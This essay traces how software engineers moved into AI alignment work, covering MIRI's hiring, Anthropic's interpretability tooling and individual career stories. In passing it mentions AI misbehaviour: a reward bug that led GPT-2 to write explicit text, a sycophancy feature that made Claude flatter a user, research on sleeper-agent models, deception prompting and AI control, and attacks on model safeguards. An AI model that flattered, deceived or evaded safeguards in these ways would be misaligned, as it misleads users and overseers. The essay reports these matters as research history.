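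Soares promised engineers clear feedback, such as whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof. But code can pass every check without making anyone less confused about alignment. Soares conceded that, for the time being, MIRI had to judge progress in reducing that confusion mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Programmers could therefore check their code quickly but got very little feedback on whether it was worth writing.

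### Criteria, workshops and retraining grants

In November 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for people with the ability of a "high-end Google programmer". Applicants needed to think naturally in mathematics or code and to care about becoming less confused about alignment. MIRI did not require a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

Soares was himself a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI, according to its staff page, and he went on to be the main author of MIRI's earlier research agenda. His career shows that a programmer could become a theoretical researcher, but one case can't show how often others would succeed.

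MIRI recruited mainly through a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Each lasted four and a half days, and the organisers paid all expenses. About half the material was on alignment and half on reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, a former software engineer who divided his time at MIRI between research and recruiting, admitted only people he thought were probably above its technical hiring bar.

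By August 2019, eight participants had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and about half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019). That December, CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) reported that 12 had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research and that MIRI had hired six workshop graduates. CFAR thought the workshops had helped cause nine of the 12 moves, but said that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise. Three of the 12 had already left those positions, two of which were internships.

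The workshops ran about nine times a year with around 15 people each, or roughly 250 places by the end of 2019. Twelve moves is about 5% of that. Some people attended more than once, and many may not have wanted a job in the field, so the remaining 95% is not a failure rate. Still, the figure suggests that finding able programmers was only the first step.

MIRI also had a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation, to retrain programmers, which it expected to take three to six months per person. There was no formal application process, and Shlegeris chose people he had met while recruiting. When he reported on the results, three people had received grants and two had finished. Both had replicated several deep reinforcement learning papers. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to move into safety later.

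Two people are too few to give a success rate. They had also prepared much as Ziegler did for OpenAI, by reimplementing papers on neural networks, which were not the focus of MIRI's research. The programme is therefore some evidence about retraining for empirical work, but almost none about whether programmers could help with theory.

### About five engineers instead of ten

In November 2018 Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), someone who had counted only two new engineers asked him what had happened. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had not announced all its hires and that the true number was around five, so he had been "off by a factor of two".

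MIRI came closer to its official target, which was easier to meet. At the end of 2017, it planned to add about ten research staff of any kind over two years. MIRI (2019) reported in its fundraising appeal that it had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020.

Shlegeris, speaking only for himself, said he had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he first believed, because fairly small differences in competence led to large differences in what people got done. This was partly because the work involved very abstract questions in computer science and software engineering. MIRI also relied heavily on advanced Haskell techniques, which made programmers who understood them more productive but held back those who found them hard to learn. MIRI hired people who knew no Haskell, but they had to be able to pick it up.

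Shlegeris's third reason was MIRI's flat management. Engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on and how, so they needed to understand the whole research programme and where their part fitted in. He thought that with more management capacity, MIRI might have been able to hire engineers who were great in many ways but lacked some of these strengths. He had also become more selective in judging whether people would do well with so little direction. MIRI increasingly offered internships or trials before permanent jobs, which delayed some hires.

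Flat management weakened part of the case for hiring engineers. Soares had said that MIRI could relax its requirements for research taste, but Shlegeris found that engineers had to make many of the decisions that depend on it. At OpenAI, by contrast, Ziegler mostly implemented other people's ideas. MIRI might have had room for more programmers if it had organised the work that way, so the shortfall is evidence about how MIRI worked as well as about how many programmers were good enough.

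MIRI was looking for more than programming ability. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur describes completing a paid trial project and attending a workshop before MIRI turned him down. Shlegeris replied under the post that Arthur was really smart and a good programmer, and had done well on the two-day project. But Shlegeris had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, and felt the workshop had confirmed this.

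Arthur replied that he would have liked to know this before he went. He had thought MIRI might mainly want developers who would enjoy working there and could teach themselves the rest. This was a reasonable reading of the 2018 criteria, which did not ask for a background in AI safety. He did have a background in theory more generally, as another MIRI researcher at the workshop described him as an expert on logic and automata theory.

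### Where the engineers went

MIRI never published a list of the five. Edward Kmett, James Payor and Jeremy Schlatter are the clearest cases among the people it announced. The appeal that introduced Schlatter also named Rafe Kennedy, who had worked at a data science startup and then as an independent researcher, but it did not say whether he was joining as an engineer.

Kmett was the best known. He maintained many of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on, and had popularised lenses, a tool for reading and changing parts of large data structures. But when MIRI announced his arrival in late 2018, it said his research was independent of the new directions and not part of its core focus. He was developing a language for writing complex programs whose properties people could be sure of. He also helped with recruiting and gave the more engineering-heavy projects some practical grounding.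 In a comment on Arthur's post, Kmett described himself as working "around the edges" and helping when a project came close to something he knew.

According to his profile on the forum LessWrong, Kmett later ran software at Groq, which makes AI chips, and then founded another hardware company, Positron AI, where he is chief technology officer. Kmett was an exceptional programmer, but his time at MIRI provides little evidence about whether programmers could speed up the research that Soares had described.

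Payor is a better test because he had spent three years at Draftable, a software startup, when MIRI (2018) announced that he was joining its research team. But he had also studied mathematics and computer science at MIT and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, so he was hardly a typical programmer.

He has since produced at least one theoretical result in MIRI's area, about two programs that must each decide whether to cooperate. In earlier work, each program cooperated if it could prove that the other would. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the apparent circularity. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself.

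Payor did not think this was a good model of making a choice. In his version, each program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other will too, and the argument no longer needs Löb's theorem. It is unclear from Payor's website whether he worked this out at MIRI, but the result shows that someone who came from a software company could contribute to the theory. In 2025 and 2026 he has mostly worked on a programming language for writing both software and mathematical proofs, which he hopes will make it much easier to check that programs do what they should.

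Schlatter was a software engineer at Google and OpenAI, where he contributed to the Dota 2 bot, before MIRI announced his hiring in December 2019. He is now a research engineer at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems' hacking abilities and whether people can control the most advanced models.

Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, another engineer, is a senior researcher there and previously worked at MIRI and Redwood Research. MIRI (2018) reported in *Summer MIRI Updates* that he had written software for self-driving cars at Cruise Automation for two years and came to MIRI through one of the workshops. He joined before Shlegeris made his forecast, so he was not one of the five.

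Three of these four engineers still work on problems related to AI safety. Schlatter and Weinstein-Raun ended up at an organisation that runs experiments on existing AI systems, so their later careers are better evidence that MIRI could spot capable engineers than that those engineers suited theoretical work. Recruits whose later careers are easy to trace may also have done better than the rest.

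### How the research ended

At the end of 2019, Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion, but he felt he understood a little more each week. He gave the example of realising that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. MIRI still believed that more research staff would mean faster progress.

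A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that it was changing course. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Some staff who had worked on the new directions were leaving, while others moved to different experiments or tried to rescue parts of the work.

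Soares did not know whether the project failed because MIRI implemented it badly, because the subject was difficult or because the theory was flawed. He did not criticise the engineers, and MIRI responded mainly by looking for better research directions. But bad implementation could include bad engineering as well as bad planning, so his statement leaves open whether the engineers were partly at fault.

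Outsiders can't tell from the work itself what the programmers contributed to the theory, because in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private by default. It did so partly because it feared that some insights would help others build more powerful AI. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. Some earlier engineering was public. In 2017 an engineering intern, Max Harms, helped build RL-Teacher, which MIRI (2017) described in a newsletter as an open-source tool for training AI systems with human feedback. It drew on the same research that Rahtz spent eight months reproducing. But RL-Teacher was empirical work, so it doesn't show what programmers contributed to the theory.

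The trial was also short. Payor had been at MIRI for about two years when the leaders gave up on the project, and Schlatter for about one. Soares had written in 2019 that research like this could go years without a sizeable result. The leaders stopped partly because he thought powerful AI might arrive too soon for such slow work to matter.

MIRI's research staff nearly doubled between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019, but its leaders became less satisfied with their progress. This is only weak evidence against the idea that strong programmers can speed up theory, since nobody knows how the project would have gone with fewer or different programmers. There is better evidence about the hiring criteria. A year before the leaders gave up, Shlegeris had already concluded that MIRI needed engineers who could cope with unusual abstraction and direct much of their own work. Being as capable as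 a good Google programmer had not been enough, even while MIRI still expected the research to succeed.

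## What engineers contributed to experiments, and which habits carried over

MIRI kept most of its results private, but the AI companies published many of theirs, and some of their papers list who did what. Anthropic's papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs, are unusually detailed about who wrote the software, ran the experiments and had the ideas. These lists cover only projects that ended in a publication and rarely mention anyone's previous job, but they show what an engineer contributed in much more detail than a job advertisement does.

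### Ziegler and training on human preferences

Daniel Ziegler, who joined OpenAI after his six weeks of preparation, was first author of its 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. The team wanted to know whether people could teach a language model a skill they can recognise but not easily define, such as summarising an article well. It took the method Rahtz had spent eight months reproducing and applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, so people compared pieces of text instead of video clips.

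Much of the engineering work was keeping these parts running together. The system had to send new text to human judges and pass their choices to the reward predictor, a network trained on those choices, while GPT-2 kept changing. Someone reorganising the code once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so GPT-2 learned to write what people liked least. The judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The text was still fluent, so a check for garbled output would have missed the fault.

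The method worked well for simple changes of style. People also liked the summaries, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. Engineers could not settle whether that counted as success by writing good code.

Ziegler said he mostly implemented the ideas of Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who were among the paper's co-authors, so he probably had more influence over how the experiment ran than over the choice of experiment. The paper appeared about 16 months after he started the job, which is quick for someone so new to machine learning.

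### Elhage and the tools for looking inside models

Nelson Elhage came from the ordinary software industry. He was one of the first engineers at Ksplice, which made software for updating the Linux kernel without a restart. By the time of his Uses This interview, *Nelson Elhage*, he had since spent seven years at Stripe, where he helped found the team behind Sorbet, a tool that finds type errors in Ruby programs before they run.

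At Anthropic he joined a team trying to reverse-engineer transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The team wanted to know what procedure a trained model follows to predict the next word of a text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues started with models of at most two layers and left out the components they found hardest to analyse.

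This kind of research involves reading and changing numbers in the middle of a model. With a small model, researchers can do that in a notebook, an interactive document that runs code. A large model may be spread over several computers, and then this method doesn't work.

Elhage solved this problem with a tool called Garcon, which he built with some help from three colleagues. A researcher gives Garcon the location of a saved model, and it starts a server that runs the model on as many processors as needed (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *Garcon*). From a notebook, the researcher can then attach a short function to any of the named points inside the model. The function can save the numbers passing through that point or replace them, for instance by setting one neuron to zero to see what the model can no longer do. Garcon finds the machine that holds that part of the model and returns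 the result. The tool took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied on a lot of software Anthropic already had. The interpretability team came to use it for essentially all its work.

Elhage also contributed to the theory. He found signs that some neurons were managing memory in the residual stream, the set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This helped the team see the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate. Chris Olah led the project and developed its foundational ideas, and the team thought it impossible to separate everyone's contributions to the theory. But the paper lists only Elhage as a core contributor to both the research and the infrastructure. Neel Nanda, a co-author who has since left Anthropic, gives special credit to Olah, Elhage and Catherine Olsson in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

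The following year Elhage was again first author, on *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which examined why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The paper used tiny networks to show that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts overlap, though this causes some interference between them.

Elhage showed that an engineer from industry can do interpretability research at a high level, but he later moved to Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training new models.

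### Olsson and induction heads

Catherine Olsson did most of the work on a 2022 follow-up about induction heads. Language models predict the 500th word of a passage better than the 50th because they have more earlier text to draw on, and the team wanted to know which part of the model uses that text. An induction head is a small component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. If a story has already mentioned "Captain Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time "Captain" appears.

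Olah noticed a bump in the training curve of a two-layer model, suggested looking at what changed there, and connected it to the model's use of earlier text. Olsson, with Olah as her mentor, led the data collection and analysis throughout and ran many experiments that did not appear in the paper. The team found that induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which models suddenly get better at using earlier text. The evidence that induction heads cause this improvement was strongest for small models.

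The practical difficulty was the number of measurements. The team switched off attention heads, the components that move information between words, one at a time at many stages of training, and tested each altered model on 10,000 examples. A larger model has more heads and each test on it takes more compute, so the compute needed for a full set of tests grows roughly as the model's size to the power of 1.33. A model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much. Olsson's data collection relied heavily on Garcon.

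The question came largely from Olah, and Olsson turned it into a long programme of experiments. Deciding which analyses to pursue and which to drop took a good deal of research judgment. Her three years in a computational neuroscience PhD may have helped with this as much as her engineering did.

### The engineering behind Scaling Monosemanticity

By late 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team could break up the activity inside a one-layer model into parts that people could understand. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the numbers inside the model as a sum of a few items from a long list. Each item is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would also work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It could have failed if the engineering had proved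 too difficult or if large models worked differently from small ones.

The autoencoder learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is the direction that feature adds. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a typical word. Around 65% were never active in a sample of ten million words and word fragments, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

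An appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* details the engineering work. Jonathan Marcus built the core of a system that ran many interdependent jobs on the computing cluster. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across several processors. Templeton and Tom Conerly expanded the collection of training data, and Marcus, with Conerly's help, wrote software to shuffle it. Neighbouring examples come from the same documents, so without shuffling the autoencoder would have learned from long runs of similar text. Andy Jones, who had written the 2021 appeal for engineers, extended the tools so that researchers could record the model's activity and insert altered activity.

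Other people relied on these tools for the analysis. Jack Lindsey led experiments in which the team turned features up or down and watched what the model did. When they turned up a feature for sycophantic praise, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius.

Many people did both engineering and research. Conerly also ran experiments on how results improved with more computing power, and Brian Chen built displays for the features and studied how the model infers emotions. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of the team's own account, describes the engineers and scientists as closely intertwined.

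A member of the team wrote in 2024 that the paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible without research engineers". The team was hiring at the time, but the list of contributions makes the claim easy to believe. This is weaker evidence about career changers, because someone can do engineering work without having been a software engineer. Nicholas Turner, a co-author, came from a PhD in which he mapped connections between brain cells. In a comment under *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones reported an early survey of 24 technical staff at Anthropic, nine of whom had PhDs in physics.

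Engineering also did not solve the hardest problem, which was measuring whether people could understand the features. The team could measure how well an autoencoder did on the formula above, but they had no sure way to measure how understandable its features were. When they tried a different form of the penalty, their measurements improved but the features became harder to interpret, and they did not know why. Nor would more computing power have settled whether a feature had the right name. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the work but objects to names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of the time that feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

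### Habits that helped

An engineer's way of reading large codebases was a good start for interpretability, but it did not replace linear algebra. In *Transformers for software engineers*, Elhage compares interpretability to reverse-engineering a large program without its source code. Researchers can watch every step of the computation, but they still have to work out what the steps are for. He rewrote a GPT-style model in Rust to make its structure easier to see. In his version, the residual stream is an object that each layer can only query or add to, and the types make it obvious that attention is the only operation that moves information from one word to another. But he also had to switch between this view and the usual mathematical one, because treating the same parts as matrices reveals structure that is hard to see in the code.

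Elhage judged the tool Garcon partly by its "time to first plot", a measure he had picked up from users of the programming language Julia. Loading even a medium-sized model can be slow, so the team kept servers running with the most popular models already loaded, which let researchers test a passing idea immediately. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Conerly similarly sped up the interface for turning features up and down.

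Engineers profile a program to find out where it spends its time and memory. Suppose a researcher wants to know which ten pieces of text, out of millions, activate each neuron most. Garcon lets the researcher keep a running top ten next to the model and send only that back to their notebook. Elhage and colleagues estimated that sending back every activation would be slower by orders of magnitude.

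Profiling also teaches people to distrust comparisons. In a post republished by Bored Reading, Elhage examined a new version of the Python interpreter that seemed to run 10–15% faster than the old one. Most of the gain came from avoiding a fault in the compiler used for both versions, and with a better compiler the new version was only 1–5% faster. The case had nothing to do with alignment, but the mistake was the same kind that Evans spotted in the scatological experiment.

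**Testing.** Conerly persuaded his colleagues to train a standard set of autoencoders at regular intervals. They could then compare every new experiment with this set and see when a code change had accidentally made results worse. Conerly and Templeton were also mainly responsible for dealing with failed tests.

Elhage has described a test suite as a classifier that predicts whether a change is safe to release. Research needs a further kind of check, because code can run perfectly and measure the wrong thing. For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the team measured how strongly one attention head feeds into another by calculating the size of a product of large matrices. To save time, their software changed the order of multiplication. That is harmless for some calculations, such as finding eigenvalues, but it can change the size of the result. With

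A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows, AB has size 1 and BA has size 0. The faulty diagram still looked sensible, because it happened to highlight the connection the team cared about most. The corrected one kept that connection but showed others that the team had missed. Comparing the shortcut with the slow method on a few random matrices would have exposed the mistake.

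Nobody lists version control as a contribution, presumably because everyone uses it. But reproducing an experiment takes more than a record of the code, because the result also depends on the data, the settings and some random numbers. Olsson's team also had saved copies of their models from different points in training. With 200 copies of each small model, they could see exactly when induction heads formed. They had only 14 or 15 copies of the largest models, which made it harder to judge the shape of the change.

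The engineering habit of debugging by isolating causes led to *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023). According to the mathematics of transformers, no single coordinate of the residual stream should be special, because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change what the model does. In real models, however, a few coordinates behaved very differently from the rest. The paper worked through the possible causes, ruling out a step that rescales the numbers between layers and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. That left Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training, which scales each coordinate separately.

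They called this conclusion provisional and suggested training a model with a simpler algorithm that has no such preference. Outside researchers took up the question and gave their answer in the title of their post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, another outside post, examines whether some directions are special for other reasons. Elhage's approach carried over almost unchanged from software, but it required enough theory to see that there was something to explain.

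Code reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake in the code than one in the thinking behind it. Anthropic's team asked outside researchers to comment on several of its papers, and some of those researchers rebuilt the experiments from scratch. People at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced results from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and his co-authors replied that this made them more confident that their findings did not come from a bug in their code. Reimplementing an experiment takes much longer than reviewing its code, so it makes sense mainly for results that other work will depend on.

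### Habits that needed changing

Software companies expect code to last, so engineers learn to make it tidy and general, but much research code runs only once. If cleaning up a script takes eight hours and saves two hours each time someone uses it again, it takes four more uses to recover the time, and many of Olsson's experiments were never published. Cleaning up is more worthwhile when code is shared. Templeton organised a clean-up of the code behind *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and nine colleagues joined in because they all had to work with it. An engineer who moves into research has to judge early whether the code they are writing will run once or be shared.

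Engineers are also used to building what they are asked for, assuming someone has checked that it is worth having. In research, it is usually safer to try a crude version first. Anthropic's team tested autoencoders on a one-layer model, then an eight-layer model, and then Claude 3 Sonnet. They also tested smaller changes first. In the formula above, an autoencoder can get around the penalty by making each fᵢ tiny and each dᵢ very long, unless the penalty accounts for the length of dᵢ. The team had prevented this by fixing every length at one. Trenton Bricken proposed including the length in the penalty instead and tested this on a related problem. Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it helped here too.

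Small-scale trials can mislead, because a method may fail on small models and work on large ones, or the reverse. But a failed small trial takes days, while a large team spent eight months building the machinery for *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

### The division of labour in 2025 and 2026

Tools remain a prominent part of what Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) presented a method for following the intermediate steps by which a model reaches an answer, along with software for displaying and checking those steps. In May 2026, the team published HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, as research in its own right, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

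Newcomers have led some of this work. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project to build a public library, announced in *Open source circuit tracing*, that lets anyone apply the 2025 method to freely available models. The method already existed, so they could begin with a fairly clear idea of what to build. Olsson had expected newcomers to contribute soonest in settled areas like this.

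People on the team can also move from building tools to leading papers. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Emmanuel Ameisen extended the software to estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer. He and Joshua Batson also designed and analysed an experiment on how the model combines several facts to reach an answer. The hosts of Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* later introduced him as lead author of a fair number of the team's recent papers. All these examples come from one well-funded team with an unusual interest in software, and smaller groups may divide the work differently.

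### Engineers who came to set research directions

Buck Shlegeris is the clearest case of a software engineer who now sets research directions for other people. After working at MIRI, he helped found Redwood Research and became its chief executive. Redwood is best known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to get around the safeguards.

He is highly regarded in the field. In 2022 he was last author, often the senior position, on a paper with Redwood colleagues and others about why neurons respond to several things at once. In 2024 he and Ziegler, with many others, co-wrote Anthropic's paper on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. MATS names him and Christiano as examples of Connectors, its term for people who originate research directions.

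Shlegeris's career is strong evidence that engineers can do more than carry out other people's plans. It is much weaker evidence of how long an ordinary engineer would need to acquire the same judgment. He spent several years at MIRI among people who debated alignment professionally, and part of his job was judging who else would be good at it. As a founder, he could also choose his research questions without an employer's permission.

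Elhage reached a similar point on a smaller scale, without starting an organisation. His *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, which followed about two years of close work with Olah, examined a puzzle that other researchers have since taken up. Betley also opened a new line of research with emergent misalignment, though he attributes much of that discovery to luck.

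## What engineers say about their own moves

The engineers who led those papers had already found work that suited them. Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, Australia, took about 18 months to find such work, and he published an unusually frank account of what went wrong. Few engineers have done the same, so readers can learn more from these accounts about what can go wrong than about how often it does.

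### Bailey's retraining

Bailey had a bachelor's degree in computer science and had worked as an engineer for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon. His only machine learning experience was half an online course. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, agreed to support him for six months while he retrained.

In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey recalls agonising for days over how much to ask for. He gave the fund three figures (50%, 75% and 100% of his earnings as a contractor) and got 75%, plus money for tutoring and computing.

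He hoped to do 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20 hours a week in total. Over four and a half months, that comes to nearly 400 hours, about twice the minimum Olsson had suggested in 2018. He reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer from scratch and worked through about three-quarters of a bootcamp's curriculum.

He had thought he would need to take a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. After getting advice, some of it from people at labs where he wanted to work, he learned the mathematics alongside the programming. He also dropped a plan to go deeper into reinforcement learning when he realized he needed to understand transformers. He doubts that MATS would have accepted him otherwise.

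So far, his story fits the optimistic view. He was an engineer with almost no background in machine learning, and five months after getting the grant he had a place in a research fellowship alongside at least three PhD students from top-20 universities.

### Two months in Berkeley

Bailey spent two months in Berkeley in early 2023 and felt afterwards that he had not got much done. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he partly attributes this to how he applied to MATS. His goal was to get in, and he had no particular research in mind, so he applied to a wide range of mentors who might take him.

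Bailey had a choice of two mentors. Beth Barnes worked on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and Owain Evans worked on aligning language models. Bailey chose Evans because he doubted that governments or AI companies would act on an alarming test result. He did not know that Barnes's group, which later became METR, was already working on evaluations of GPT-4. He thinks he might have learned how seriously one company took such tests if he had talked to both mentors before choosing.

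Evans had a list of projects, but they were not ready when the fellows arrived. While waiting, Bailey and another fellow tested whether prompting GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deception. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it because he feared it would help people make models more capable. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision, and he pushed fewer ideas of his own afterwards.

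He also spent a lot of time on mathematics. Many of the people around him wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, and he was trying to learn the skills he thought this would take. He later decided he should have built on his engineering instead, because he would never catch up with people who had mathematics degrees and had competed in international olympiads.

Bailey was much more positive in his testimonial for the fellowship, MATS's *Jay Bailey*, which calls the programme "an excellent environment to get productive work done". He may have meant both accounts, since both praise the useful contacts he made there. But nobody who read only the testimonial would guess how little research he thought he had done, which is a reason to be wary of other people's testimonials too.

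### An abandoned sprint

Bailey decided to move into interpretability, which seemed easy enough to get into and likely to be useful even if alignment proved fairly hard. This was two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 and governments started paying attention to evaluations.

Things went well at first, because much of the work was engineering and he could finally use his linear algebra. He applied to MATS again, this time only to work with Neel Nanda, and had to complete a two-week research sprint with a teammate.

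The teammate already had a project in mind. Because of their time zones, the teammate worked first each day, so Bailey always felt a day behind. After a week the teammate, who was doing most of the work, suggested that they each continue alone. Bailey had no idea what to do next and gave up after a couple of days. He came to think this was lucky, because if they had got in together, he would have spent another two months on work that didn't suit him.

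This was largely a failure of research judgment, as the sceptics would expect. In the comments under *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey wrote that he could take the first obvious step or two, using techniques from Nanda's demonstrations, but then struggled to think of the next one. He also had trouble working back from a large goal to a smaller one.

He suspected that boredom made these problems worse. No interpretability problem had ever fascinated him, and he found the daily work a chore. He thought he had a reasonable chance of becoming okay at the research with enough time and mentoring, but that other people would get there faster and be a better use of an organisation's money.

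### Handing over the engineering

By then Bailey had accepted six months of funding to work on interpretability with Joseph Bloom. They were studying decision transformers, which learn to predict another AI system's moves from records of it performing a task. The training also teaches them to do badly on request. Bailey and Bloom hoped to find something like a goal inside one of these models.

The collaboration started badly. Bailey had trouble getting the software to run on his computer. He also struggled to put in the hours. He thought he had a general productivity problem, and only later realised that he didn't know how to begin. When he needed more information, he blamed himself for not being smarter and put off asking Bloom.

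Eventually they found an arrangement that worked. Bloom listed engineering tasks he wanted done but had put off, and Bailey did them. Bailey explains the benefit with comparative advantage, the economic idea that two people can get more done by dividing work according to what each gives up to do it, even if one of them is better at everything.

Bailey supposed, for illustration, that Bloom could do five times as much research as he could but only twice as much engineering. If Bailey can produce 1 unit of either in a week, Bloom can produce 5 units of research or 2 of engineering. Say the project needs 2 units of engineering over the next two weeks.

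- If Bloom does the engineering, it takes him one week. He produces 5 units of research in the other week and Bailey produces 2 over the two weeks, for a total of 7.
- If Bailey does the engineering, it takes him both weeks. Bloom spends both on research and produces 10 units.

The team gives up 5 units of research if Bloom does the 2 units of engineering but only 2 if Bailey does, so giving the work to Bailey leaves the team with 3 more units of research.

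Bloom also has to explain what he wants. A week of his time is worth 5 units of research, so three working days of explaining over the two weeks would cancel the whole gain. Bailey kept this time short by taking on many small tasks. The arithmetic also holds only if Bloom would otherwise have done the engineering himself. If he would never have got round to a task, Bailey's work on it may have improved the project but saved Bloom no time.

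Almost all the analysis in the published results was Bloom's, but Bailey had made or improved many of the figures. Bailey, an engineer, had been stuck on the research but still sped up the project, which supports the optimists.

The arrangement is less helpful for learning research judgment. If Bailey's research output is r units a week, the gain from giving him the engineering is 5 − 2r, which falls to zero when r reaches 2.5. Until then, the team produces more by keeping him off research, but he gets little of the practice that might raise r. A team that wants its engineers to become researchers may have to accept less output for a while.

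### Bailey's later career

By the end of 2023, AI companies had agreed to let people test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK government had committed £100 million to a taskforce on AI safety, so Bailey's old reason for avoiding evaluations no longer held. He applied to Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and got far in its hiring process but wasn't hired. Then the taskforce hired him. He had planned to leave the field if he couldn't find a job and was turned down for funding twice.

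Bailey spent 18 months at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. His forum profile, *Jay Bailey*, lists his current job as Head of Technology and Standards at Arcadia Impact. There he has reviewed code from outside contributors and led the technical side of Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that Arcadia maintained under contract to the institute. He was able to do this work from Australia.

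Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for $50,000 to keep the project going, lists METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the collection's users. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection, according to the nonprofit's *inspect-evals 0.22.0*.

Bailey's move succeeded, but he ended up doing work that centers on software engineering. He had predicted this fairly well before he went to Berkeley, when his first choice was to become a research engineer.

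### A web developer who joined Anthropic

Dan Valentine doubted that he had the right skills for AI safety work. He was a full-stack developer, working on both the part of a product that users see and the servers behind it. He spent much of his time discussing plans with product managers and building web pages with React. AI safety organisations mostly seemed to want machine-learning engineers or people who were very comfortable with infrastructure and distributed systems.

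He considered looking for an organisation that needed someone like him, such as Ought, which was unusual in building a product for users. He also considered learning enough about infrastructure to fill one of the more common engineering jobs. He was excited about both options and planned to ask people about them at a conference.

In September 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $25,000 to spend a year moving into technical alignment research. He joined MATS in summer 2023, with Ethan Perez as his mentor, and is now a member of technical staff at Anthropic, where he works mainly on safety and alignment research.

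During the fellowship, Valentine worked on a study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues on whether weaker models could judge the answers of stronger ones. The team gave only the stronger models the information needed to answer a set of questions. They found that the weaker models answered more truthfully when the models debating in front of them were more persuasive.

Dan Valentine was clearly doing more than building web pages. ML Anthology lists seven publications under *Valentine, Dan*, including this one, on which he was third of ten authors. He was second of 16 on a 2025 paper about failed attempts to find images that would get past the safeguards of many different models.

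In MATS's *Dan Valentine*, Valentine credits Perez with great advice on the direction of the research. Perez also got the team access to more models and a larger computing budget, and introduced them to people who became collaborators. Valentine therefore had an experienced researcher's help with the decisions that Bailey struggled to make alone. His case shows that a background in web development need not keep someone out of alignment research, but it gives little evidence of how he would have done without that help.

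### Two attempts that took longer

At the start of 2022, another senior developer expected to become a research engineer at an AI lab within about six months. Two years later, the successes the developer described were still individual projects, not a permanent job.

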